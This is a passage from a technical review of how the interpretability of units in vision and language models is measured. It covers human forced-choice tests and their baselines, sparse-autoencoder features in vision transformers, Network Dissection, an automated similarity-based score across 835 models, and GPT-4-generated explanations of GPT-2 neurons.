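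Knowing what a unit responds to least tells us something about the unit, but often little of use. Borowski and colleagues, for example, measured activations before InceptionV1 sets negative values to zero. After that step, the next layer receives the same value whether an image took the neuron slightly or far below zero.

### Correcting the scores

In the 2023 study, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32, so ResNet-50 looked slightly clearer. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's baseline from its score, which reverses the order. ViT-B/32 is then about 26 points above its baseline (they report 27), and ResNet-50 is 23 above.

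Subtraction has a problem of its own, however. Suppose that people understood every unit in both models perfectly and scored 100%. ResNet-50 would be 40 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 would be 46.4 points above, so the transformer would still come out ahead. A fairer measure divides the gain by the room available above the baseline:

(score − baseline) / (100 − baseline)

Colin and colleagues do not make this second calculation. It is new here and uses their figures:

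| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Baseline in the control experiment | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Points above the baseline | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Room above the baseline | 40.0 | 46.4 |
| Share of that room gained | 57.5% | 56.9% |

The two models are now tied at about 57%. Uncertainty in the baselines alone could move either figure by about two points, so the remaining difference is not meaningful.

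The formula gives the share of trials in which people understand the unit, assuming that they guess when neither understanding nor elimination works, and that elimination is equally likely to work whether or not they understand the unit. The second assumption may be wrong. Elimination might work mostly on units that are already easy to understand, in which case the formula corrects too much or too little. The middle-ranked images might also have distracted people, and the two experiments used different participants. The tie is therefore an estimate, but it rests on a more plausible assumption than either the raw scores or the subtraction.

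### What survives of the 2023 finding

The ranking of the nine models is unreliable because Colin and colleagues measured the baseline for only two of them, and the baselines for the other seven could differ just as much. A raw score of 80% becomes 50% on the corrected scale if the baseline is 60%, and 60% if the baseline is 50%. That difference is large enough to reorder models whose raw scores are all near 80%. The suggestion that the newest models had become less interpretable is therefore unproven, and the corrected scores for ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50 don't support it.

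Unequal baselines could hide a modest advantage for the bigger models, but not a large one. A model with a raw score of 80% cannot get much above 60% on the corrected scale unless its baseline is below chance, and ResNet-50 is already at 57.5% on that scale.

This conclusion applies to individual neurons and channels in models of up to 89 million parameters, and to how well people recognise the images that activate a unit most. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes concepts correspond to single units. If a larger model stores clear concepts as patterns across many neurons, people who look at one neuron at a time could miss any improvement. Colin and colleagues therefore used dictionary features in their main study, with tasks that people could not answer by ruling out a second image.

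## Human tests of dictionary features in vision models

Models may differ in how widely they spread their concepts across neurons, so a comparison based on single neurons could rank them wrongly.

### Neurons and dictionary directions in the same layers

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, looked for this effect in two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and the older VGG16. They paired each of 80 neurons from each network with a dictionary direction from the same layer. To find the direction, they collected the 300 images that excited the neuron most, split the layer's activity on those images into ten directions, and kept the one that was most often the strongest. They split the activity using non-negative matrix factorization, which allows no negative numbers in the directions or their strengths, rather than an SAE. The directions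 mattered at least as much to the networks' answers as the neurons did.

Participants then took a forced-choice test on either the neurons or the directions. The researchers matched the categories of the minimal and maximal reference images so that participants could not reject a query image just because it showed the wrong kind of animal. About 130 people completed the test for each network.

| | Neurons | Dictionary directions | Gain |
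|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |

The two networks' neurons are about equally clear, but ResNet-50's dictionary directions score 3.6 points higher than the other network's. ResNet-50 is also the better classifier (76% accuracy on ImageNet against 72%), although it has less than a fifth as many parameters.

The likely reason is that ResNet-50 spreads its concepts over more neurons. The researchers measured this with a formula that gives a direction *x* across *n* neurons the score

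*H*(*x*) = (√*n* − ‖*x*‖₁ / ‖*x*‖₂) / (√*n* − 1)

where ‖*x*‖₁ is the sum of the entries and ‖*x*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four neurons, (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1 because it lies on a single neuron, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59, and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. The average was 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG16. That fits the superposition account but doesn't prove it.

People did better on dictionary directions from later layers in both networks (correlations of 0.35 and 0.38), but their performance on neurons showed no significant trend with depth.

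ResNet-50's lead over VGG16 is tentative because it is smaller than the 6.4-point gap between the ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 baselines in the forced-choice control, and because the researchers judged that matching the categories only partly prevented elimination. The advantage of directions over neurons is better supported. In ResNet-50, it was 4.7 points with the usual reference images and almost doubled when elimination became harder, so elimination probably did not cause it.

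### Six models and one set of photographs

In their main study, Colin and colleagues dropped the forced choice. They compared six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and ViT-B, had learned to sort images into labelled categories. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on very large collections of images for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with text. ViT-S has about 21 million parameters, and the other five models have about 86 million each.

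The researchers trained an SAE on each model's final representation, using ImageNet's training images. Each SAE had ten times as many features as the representation had dimensions, which gave 3,840 features for ViT-S and 7,680 for each of the other models.

The researchers chose one photograph from each of 559 broad categories and used the same photographs for every model, because picking features at random might have meant comparing one model's animal features with another's texture features. For each photograph, they took the three features that contributed most to a classifier's answer, excluding features active on more than a tenth of all image patches. This gave 1,677 trials and between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

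For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image that excites it, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature is active. Some participants then had to point to the feature in a new photograph, and others had to describe it. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 people who passed the quality checks.

### How the two tasks work

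In the pointing task, a participant clicks on the part of a new photograph where they expect the feature to be active. The researchers compare the click with a heatmap of that photograph and call the result localizability.

Let *p* be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than the value at the click, and let *p*_μ be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

*s* = 0.5 × *p* / *p*_μ  if *p* is below *p*_μ

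*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *p*_μ) / (1 − *p*_μ)  otherwise

For example, suppose a feature responds to dogs' ears. A few very high values on the ears pull the mean up, so perhaps 70% of the pixels lie below it and *p*_μ = 0.70. If someone clicks on an ear, at a point with a higher value than 94% of the image, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.90. A click on the grass, at the 35th percentile, would score 0.25.

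Clicking on a spot with average activity scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. But clicking at random scores 0.75 − 0.5*p*_μ on average, which is 0.40 in this example. The true baseline therefore still varies between features and is usually lower for features concentrated in a small area. This should lower the scores of models with concentrated features, yet those models scored higher.

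In the description task, participants write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers call what this task measures semanticity and score it in two ways:

- Plausibility is how well the description matches the images that activate the feature. CLIP turns the text and nine image crops into vectors and measures their similarity. Descriptions paired with images from a different feature score 0.19 on average.
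- Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, according to a language model that turns sentences into vectors.

### The supervised model came out ahead

The table gives the median localizability, plausibility and agreement, and the average confidence.

| Model | Learned from | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled categories | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
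| ViT-B | Labelled categories | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on localizability, plausibility and agreement. The differences in plausibility are larger than they look because the scale effectively starts at 0.19. ViT-B is 0.083 above that level and SigLIP is 0.063 above it.

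People were most confident about DINOv2, even though it came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. People's confidence that they understand a feature is therefore a poor guide to whether they do, which is a problem for any study in which researchers inspect units and report how many make sense to them.

The pointing results depend partly on how the researchers made the heatmaps. When they rescored the same clicks using a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP stayed far behind, so the pointing task is good evidence that their features are less clear than ViT-B's, but it is much weaker evidence about DINOv3 and CLIP.

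The descriptions give firmer support for a gap between supervised and foundation models. Using CLIP to score plausibility was risky because CLIP was also one of the models under test, so the researchers repeated the scoring with six other image-text models. Both supervised models scored higher than all four foundation models each time. CLIP's rank among the foundation models was less stable, falling from first to third when BLIP was the scorer.

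Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features that are useful for the task but hard for people to understand. A more ordinary explanation is that the test may favour models that learned to sort images into categories, because the photographs came from ImageNet and the researchers chose features by their importance for ImageNet categories. The gap might be smaller for features that matter in other tasks.

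### The one comparison of size

ViT-S and ViT-B are the only pair of models in the study that differ mainly in size, and the larger one, ViT-B, does better. Localizability rises from 80.3 in ViT-S to 86.0 in ViT-B and agreement rises from 0.493 to 0.519, while plausibility stays level. With the alternative heatmaps, ViT-B still leads by 4.6 points.

The two SAEs reconstruct their models' activity almost equally well, so reconstruction quality doesn't explain the difference. Dictionary size might explain it, because ViT-B's dictionary has twice as many entries, so its features may be narrower and easier to locate.

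One pair of networks cannot show that larger models generally have clearer features. The difference between these two could come from training details or from chance variation between training runs. It is also much smaller than differences among models of the same size, such as the 15 points between ViT-B and DINOv2, so in this study how a model learned mattered more than a fourfold increase in parameters.

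### Is capability unrelated to interpretability?

Colin and colleagues conclude that a model's capability is a poor predictor of how interpretable it is. They compared the human scores with the models' performance on three tasks: classifying ImageNet photographs, labelling every part of a scene (segmentation), and identifying which patches belong to the same object (grouping).

| Correlation with | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
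|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, but with only six models a correlation must be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.48 runs from roughly −0.93 to 0.54. The data are therefore compatible with a strong trade-off between capability and interpretability, no relationship, or a moderate positive one. The classification and segmentation results lean towards a trade-off.

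The two DINO models classify best and the supervised models have the clearest features, but the two groups also differ in their training data and in what they were trained to do. Even a reliable negative correlation between capability and clarity would therefore not show that capability makes features harder to understand.

### Local features and broad categories

Two properties did correlate with the human scores. One was locality, which is how concentrated a feature's activity is in a small part of the image. The researchers measured it by applying the formula for *H* to each heatmap, so a feature active on a single pixel would score 1 and one equally active everywhere would score 0. A model's average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

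This makes intuitive sense, because people know where to look when a feature is active only on dogs' ears, but when it is active across half the scene they have to guess what all those regions have in common.

However, some of the correlation may come from the method, because the researchers used the same kind of heatmap to show participants where the feature is, score their clicks and measure locality. They also used it to crop the images with which CLIP scores a description, so a crop could miss much of a spread-out feature. The cropping problem seems minor, because the supervised models stayed ahead when the researchers used whole images.

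The other property was agreement with people about broad categories. In an odd-one-out test, people see three images, such as a buffalo, a spider and some grass, and choose the one least like the others. The six models made the same choice as people between 41% and 51% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Models that matched people's choices more often also had clearer features, with correlations of about 0.85 on all three measures. The correlations were weaker and not significant on a second set of broad comparisons. All six models closely matched people's judgments of fine visual differences, but this agreement did not predict clarity.

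The evidence that agreement about broad categories predicts localizability is weaker than these figures suggest. Colin and colleagues describe their correlations as Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the models. But when recalculated from the scores for each model in a companion abstract, Colin, Oliver and Serre's *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, the published values match Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves. Recalculated by rank, localizability has a correlation of 0.77 with agreement about broad categories and −0.75 with classification accuracy, and neither is significant. By this measure, the evidence for capability as a predictor is about as strong as the evidence for agreement about broad categories.

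The study's main analysis tested nine properties against three human scores, giving 27 correlations. Only the correlation between locality and plausibility would remain significant after a strict correction for that many comparisons.

### What DINOv3 suggests about training

DINOv3 scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on localizability, and the two models classified photographs about equally well. Colin and colleagues find this encouraging because DINOv3's developers deliberately promoted local features.

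*DINOv3* (2025) reports that as large models were trained for longer, classification kept improving, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000 training steps. The models had begun to represent patches in unrelated parts of an image similarly. To fix this, the developers used Gram anchoring, which compares every pair of patches in an image and trains the model to keep their similarities close to those in an earlier version of itself. Segmentation improved within 10,000 steps.

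However, DINOv3's developers applied Gram anchoring only to a model with 7 billion parameters. They then trained smaller models, including the ViT-B version that participants saw, to imitate the large one without Gram anchoring. The small model may have inherited local features from the large one, but DINOv3 also differed from DINOv2 in its training data and patch size. The comparison does not show which of these differences made its features clearer.

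The decline during training still matters for the question of scale. It occurred in models with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and in the larger one segmentation fell below its early level. If people find local features easier to understand, longer training could make features less clear while the model gets better at classification. Testing people on versions of a model saved during training would show whether this happens. The remedy, Gram anchoring, may also work differently at different sizes. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a variant of it made ViT-B much better at matching corresponding parts of different views, but did not consistently do so for the larger ViT-L.

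Changing a model and testing it again gives better evidence than correlations among six models. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) used the pointing task to compare DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had trained further on people's judgements of which images look alike. The extra training raised localizability from 71.2 to 86.8, about the level of the supervised ViT-B, without changing the model's size. The features also became visibly more local. DINOv3 scored 78.1 in this analysis, not significantly different from the original DINOv2's score.

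The improvement came with a drop in ImageNet accuracy from 84% to 77%. Colin and colleagues think the model may classify less well because its features now use less of the surrounding scene. The result also shows that the six-model correlations are little help in predicting what will work. Agreement with people about fine visual differences did not predict clarity in the main study, yet the extra training used judgements about such differences and improved clarity.

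### How much depends on the dictionary

The SAEs left about 28% of the variation in activity unexplained in the two supervised models but only 10% in SigLIP. Colin and colleagues argue that reconstruction quality cannot explain the supervised models' lead, because those models have the worst reconstructions. But the missing activity might be the part that people would find hardest to understand, which would make the supervised models look easier to understand than they are. Missing activity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since DINOv2 and DINOv3 have similar reconstructions but very different localizability scores.

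An SAE can also find different features if training starts from different random numbers. When the researchers trained a second SAE for each model, between 50% and 84% of the original features reappeared. When they counted only those features, the localizability scores changed by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models still scored higher than the foundation models.

All these results concern the last layers of the network. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people rated neurons and SAE features from every layer without knowing which they were looking at. SAE features were clearer than neurons throughout, but those in the middle layers were harder to understand than those near the beginning or end. Some middle-layer features represented the space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. A ranking of models based on their last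 layers might not hold for their middle layers.

The type of SAE could matter too. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe features and then predict their activity from captions of image patches. Averaged over three image collections, features from a standard SAE scored 0.32 for SigLIP, 0.28 for DINOv2 and 0.17 for a supervised ViT. With an SAE that builds up its reconstruction one feature at a time, SigLIP scored lowest, at 0.29, compared with 0.39 for DINOv2 and 0.36 for the ViT. With the type of SAE that Colin and colleagues used, all three models averaged about 0.1 or less, and the ViT scored lowest.

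These automated scores are weaker evidence than the human tests. The captions leave out much of what is in an image, and Chiaburu and colleagues checked their method with only 16 people and two features. But if the type of SAE can change how the models rank on an automated score, it might also change how they rank in human tests. Colin and colleagues' main study used only one type.

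## Automated comparisons across many vision models

Having people test units is expensive. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel report in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the conference version of their 2024 paper, that the comparison of nine vision models cost at least $12,000. Testing every unit in hundreds of models the same way would cost more than a billion dollars. Researchers have tried two main ways of having a computer judge the units instead, and the results point in opposite directions.

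### Matching units to labelled regions

The older method comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. They assembled a collection of images, Broden, with labels for more than a thousand objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. The method then tests each unit against each concept:

1. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images.
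2. Mark the regions of each image where the unit exceeds that level (*M*).
3. Compare them with the regions that carry the concept's label (*L*), by dividing the area of overlap by the total area that the two cover:

IoU = Σ|*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ|*M* ∪ *L*|

4. If the result is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector of that concept. If several concepts pass, keep the best match.

Suppose a unit's marked regions contain 5,000 pixels, of which 3,000 lie on chairs, and chairs cover 40,000 pixels in all. Counting the overlap once, the two areas cover 42,000 pixels, so the score is 3,000 / 42,000 ≈ 0.07. The unit counts as a chair detector even though it misses most chair pixels and two fifths of its marked pixels are not on chairs. The threshold is lenient, but Bau and colleagues found that changing it did not alter how networks ranked.

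A layer's result is the number of different concepts that its units detect, so ten chair detectors add only one.

The automatic labels fit later layers better than early ones. Bau and colleagues took AlexNet units that people could interpret and asked raters whether each unit's label described most of the image patches that excite it. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first convolutional layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of those written by people. The method therefore misses many early units that people understand.

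### More concepts in newer networks

In the last convolutional layer, ResNet-152 detected the most concepts, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Bau and colleagues concluded that networks with more layers appear to be more interpretable. GoogLeNet is an exception, since it has more layers than VGG-16 but detected fewer concepts.

The count also depends on how many units a layer has. ResNet-152's last convolutional layer has 2,048 units and AlexNet's has 256. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) warn in a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, that the count may favour large networks. When they divided the number of concepts by the number of units, VGG ranked first.

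In a more controlled experiment, Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 units to 768 and replaced the layers after it with a simple average. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the layer detected many more concepts. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not add significantly more. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet had reached the limit of how many concepts it could separate, or that recognising scenes requires only a limited number of them.

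Longer training also produced more detectors. AlexNet learned from 2.4 million photographs of places, using 256 per training step. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 steps, or slightly more than one pass through the photographs. Some units changed what they detected during training, such as one that detected roads before it detected cars.

Networks with more object detectors also tended to do better when the researchers reused the networks' last layer for new classification tasks. But the networks formed two clusters, with those trained on labelled images ahead of the others on both measures, so the kind of training could explain much of the correlation.

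Other experiments show that a network can be accurate without readable units. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The number of detected concepts fell by 80%, though the network would classify equally well if its next step undid the rotation. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, also reduced the count significantly, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

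### A program takes the forced-choice test

Zimmermann and colleagues kept the forced-choice test but replaced the human participant with a program. The program uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look. DreamSim turns images into vectors using several vision networks, which its developers tuned to match people's judgements of similarity.

For each trial, let *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ be the maximal and minimal reference images, and *q*⁺ and *q*⁻ the query images that activate the unit strongly and weakly. If *s*(*q*, *E*) is a query image's average similarity to a set of references, the program computes

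*D* = [*s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)] − [*s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻)]

The first bracket is large if the strong query image looks more like the maximal references than the minimal ones. The second is the same comparison for the weak query image. The program then converts *D* into a probability of choosing correctly:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α*D*))

If *D* is zero, *p* is 0.5, the same as guessing. The constant α controls how quickly *p* rises with *D*. The researchers set α using human answers for 5% of the units that people had tested. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of *p* over 20 trials.

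The human answers came from the nine-model study. Zimmermann and colleagues had released them as a dataset, partly so that others could build such a score. Across the units in that study, the automated score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy. The researchers estimate that noise in the human figures alone limits the correlation to about 0.82.

They also tested the score on units that nobody had judged before. They selected the 42 units with the highest predicted scores and the 42 with the lowest from GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and tested 236 new participants on them. Participants did best on the units with high predicted scores, worse on randomly chosen units, and worst on the units with low predicted scores. This is good evidence that the score separates easy units from hard ones in these two networks.

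The evidence that the automated measure can rank whole models is weaker than it looks. Its average scores had a correlation of 0.98 with average human scores, but that figure covers 14 sets of results from only nine models, because people took several versions of the test for two of them. If the extra sets come from the harder versions, where human accuracy fell sharply, they could produce a high correlation almost by themselves. LPIPS, an older similarity measure, also reached 0.98 for whole models, although its correlation for individual units was only about 0.5.

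### 835 models

The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, leaving out each model's first and last layers. Nearly all the models came from timm, a public library, and all were trained on ImageNet, at least in the final stage.

Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5 (−0.50 in the paper's text and −0.54 in a chart), so accuracy accounts for 25% to 30% of the variation among models.

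Some accurate models nevertheless scored nearly as high. No other model in the survey beat any of these on both measures:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| A version of ResNet-34 | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| A version of ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 Small, a vision transformer | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36, which combines convolution and attention | 88.1% | 0.864 |

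This ResNet-50 is 12 points more accurate than GoogLeNet, but its score is only 0.007 lower, so a model can be much more accurate than GoogLeNet and have units that are almost as consistent. The score falls more steeply among the most accurate models.

The survey relates the score to accuracy rather than parameter count, so it is evidence about capability more than size. It also mixes many designs. For example, normalization layers scored lower than convolutional and linear layers, so a model's average depends partly on which kinds of layers it contains.

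### A tail of unclear units

The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every model. Most of the difference between models came from their lowest-scoring ones, and some models had a distinct group of units that scored only slightly above 0.5.

A small group of unclear units can make a large difference to a model's average score. Suppose that in two models, clear units score 0.92 and unclear units score 0.55. If 2% of the units are unclear in the first model and 20% in the second, the averages are 0.91 and 0.85. That gap is more than half the range of the whole survey, even though 80% of the second model's units are as clear as the clear units in the first.

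Architecture seems to explain some of the tail. The four models with the most variable units were all ResMLP or gMixer networks, which use simple layers instead of attention to combine information from different parts of an image. The researchers show one very unclear unit from each model, and three of these units are in the layers that combine this information. Such units may be unclear because of what their layer does, regardless of the model's accuracy.

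Another possibility is that the concepts are clear but spread over many neurons. Colin and colleagues link the tail to superposition, and a small experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues is consistent with this. In one layer of ResNet-50, neurons averaged 0.854, while features from an SAE with ten times as many entries reached 0.922. In one layer of GoogLeNet, neurons averaged 0.912, and SAEs brought no clear gain. The two networks' SAE features therefore scored about equally well, even though GoogLeNet's neurons scored higher. The experiment covered only one layer of each network, but if the result holds more widely, GoogLeNet's lead may reflect how it arranges its concepts more than which concepts it has.

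### Layer position and width

Scores started high, fell over roughly the first fifth of the layers, rose for most of the rest and dropped again in the last tenth. The researchers report a correlation of 0.85 between depth and score for convolutional and linear layers, but they calculated it after sorting layers into 30 groups and averaging each group. For individual layers, the correlation is about 0.4, so depth is a weak predictor of how clear any particular layer will be.

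Wider layers also scored higher. The correlation was 0.94 across five groups of convolutional and linear layers, but only 0.26 across individual layers. Zimmermann and colleagues take this as a hint that widening a network would make it more interpretable. But they measured a layer's width relative to other layers in the same network, and wide layers may differ from narrow ones in other ways, such as their depth in the network, so the result does not show that a wide network has clearer units than a narrow one.

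*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why extra width might not be enough. Under its assumptions, each neuron in an ideal classifier represents exactly one concept if the layer has as many neurons as there are concepts, activations cannot be negative, and training favours small activations. With more neurons than concepts, the proof guarantees only that the layer contains the concepts in some linear mixture. Neurons would no longer need to represent several concepts each, but the proof does not rule it out.

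### The score during training

Following one model through training can separate the effects of accuracy and design, which comparing different models cannot do. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) and scored it after each epoch.

Even before training, the model's units scored above 0.5 on average, apparently because many responded to colour. During the first epoch, the average increased to about 0.93, mostly because scores rose in later layers. It then declined for the rest of training while accuracy kept improving.

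The researchers suggest that a network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colours and basic shapes, because these quickly improve its performance. A detector for blue, for instance, helps it recognise a picture of a fish. They think more complex detectors later replace the simple ones. Consistent with this, the units they examined from among those whose scores fell most responded to simple visual features after the first epoch and to less clear-cut ones at the end of training.

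This is the study's most direct evidence that better training can make units less clear, because the architecture and size stay the same. But it comes from a single network, and the score after 100 epochs reflects both higher accuracy and more time for units to change.

### Why the two methods disagree

The Machine Interpretability Score ranks GoogLeNet first of 835 models, but Network Dissection ranked it second to last of five architectures. Network Dissection tests whether a unit matches a named concept on its list, while the Machine Interpretability Score tests whether the images that activate a unit look alike.

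If the strongest images for the chair detector from the earlier example showed an office, a garden, a barber's shop and a church, Network Dissection would count the unit because the marked regions overlap with chairs. But DreamSim compares whole images, and these four scenes look very different, so the unit could score close to 0.5. A unit that responds to round things on white backgrounds would score high because its images of plates, coins and clock faces would look alike, but it might not match any one label well enough for Network Dissection to count it.

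Network Dissection's count also depends on how varied the units' concepts are. Early in training, 50 units might all respond to blue. Each would get a high similarity score, but together they would add only one concept to the count. If they then became detectors for 50 different objects, the count would rise by 49 and the average similarity score would probably fall. This could explain why ResNet-50's similarity score peaked at about the stage of training when object detectors were only starting to appear in AlexNet. The two networks learned from different images, so confirming this would require applying both methods to the same training run.

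Both results could be true. Later training may give a network more units that people can name, while making it harder to predict from a few examples which new images will activate a given unit.

### What an automated score can miss

A program that imitates the forced-choice test inherits its flaws. One is elimination, the shortcut that let people score above 50% even when the maximal references were uninformative. Suppose that a unit's maximal references are a random jumble, so both query images resemble them equally. The terms with *E*⁺ then cancel, leaving

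*D* = *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)

This is positive if the minimal images resemble one another more than they resemble the strong query image. The unit would then score above 0.5 even though its maximal references give no information about it.

In the human control experiment, this baseline differed by 6.4 points between two models. Scores in the survey span about 11 points, so differences of that size could change the ranking of many models. Running the program with middle-ranked images as the maximal references would measure the baseline for all 835 models without human participants.

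The main survey also used only the images that activate each unit most or least. In a version with less extreme query images, GoogLeNet still ranked above the other eight models that people had tested, but the reference images remained extreme. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that a description of a unit should predict its activity across all inputs. By choosing the most informative images for people to label and combining their answers statistically, they cut the estimated cost of such a test from $108,000 to $720. They used this method to compare ways of describing units in two vision models, but it could also compare the models themselves.

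Zimmermann and colleagues also warn that if developers start training models to do well on a proxy, the models could score highly even though people still cannot understand how they work.

### Later evidence on accuracy

Recent work only partly supports the negative relation between classification accuracy and feature clarity. In 2026 tests with human participants, the better classifiers among six vision transformers tended to have less clear features, but the correlation was not significant.

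*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) rated neurons in ImageNet models with a different automated method. The method takes the images that activate a neuron most strongly, crops them to the part that activates it, turns the crops into vectors with a model such as CLIP, and rates the neuron's clarity from those vectors. Vision transformers usually scored lower than convolutional networks, which fits the survey, since many of the most accurate models are transformers. But among convolutional networks, the smaller and less accurate ones usually scored lower, the reverse of the survey's overall trend.

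Both patterns could hold at once. If transformers are more accurate than convolutional networks but have less clear neurons, a survey that mixes them will show a negative correlation even if accuracy and clarity rise together within each family. The low ratings for transformers may also be partly due to the method, because Dreyer and colleagues had to crop images for them more crudely. Calculating the survey's correlation separately for each family would show how much of it comes from the difference between designs.

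## Automated explanation scores for language-model neurons

Describing neurons by hand is slow, so in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe the MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. They scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. Most scored poorly, and scores were lower for larger models. Cammarata, who had the initial idea for the project, has since come to believe that people can understand most neurons even in very large models. Whether the 2023 results count against that view depends on what the score measures.

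### Describe, simulate, compare

The method uses three models. The subject model contains the neuron, the explainer writes a description of it, and the simulator predicts the neuron's activity from that description.

1. Researchers run tens of thousands of text excerpts, each 64 tokens long, through the subject model. The explainer receives five excerpts that activate the neuron very strongly, along with the activation on every token, and writes a short description.
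2. The simulator receives the description and some new excerpts, but not the activations. For each token, it predicts the activation as a number from 0 to 10.
3. The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations across all tokens.

Usually, five of the new excerpts activate the neuron strongly and five are chosen at random. Most neurons are rarely active, so a purely random sample might contain no strong activations to predict.

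If *a* is the real activation on a token, *s* is the simulated one, and a bar marks an average, the score is

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*s* − *s̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*s* − *s̄*)²)

The table compares two descriptions of a hypothetical neuron that responds to amounts of money, using the text "Anna paid forty euros yesterday".

| | Anna | paid | forty | euros | yesterday | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
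| Real activity | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 0 | |
| Simulated from "names of currencies" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Simulated from "amounts of money" | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0.98 |

For the first description, the averages are 3 and 2. The numerator is 60 and the denominator is √(72 × 80) ≈ 75.9, so the score is 0.79. The description is too narrow, but it still scores well because it gets the strongest word right. Doubling all the simulated values would not change the score.

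Bills and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the subject model's output changes. The score is 1 minus the ratio of this change to the change from fixing the neuron at its average value. This takes a lot of computation, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores.

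### The findings of 2023

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average score of about 0.15 for GPT-2 XL. OpenAI reported in its announcement that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. Most of these high-scoring neurons were not very interesting, and the team also found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not explain well.

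Scores were lower in later layers. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) found in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were mostly in early layers. Scores also fell as the subject model grew; Atkinson and Feucht write that they "plummet".

The average explanation score rose slowly as the explainer model got stronger, and people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. Larger simulators predicted neuron activations better, but not as well as people.

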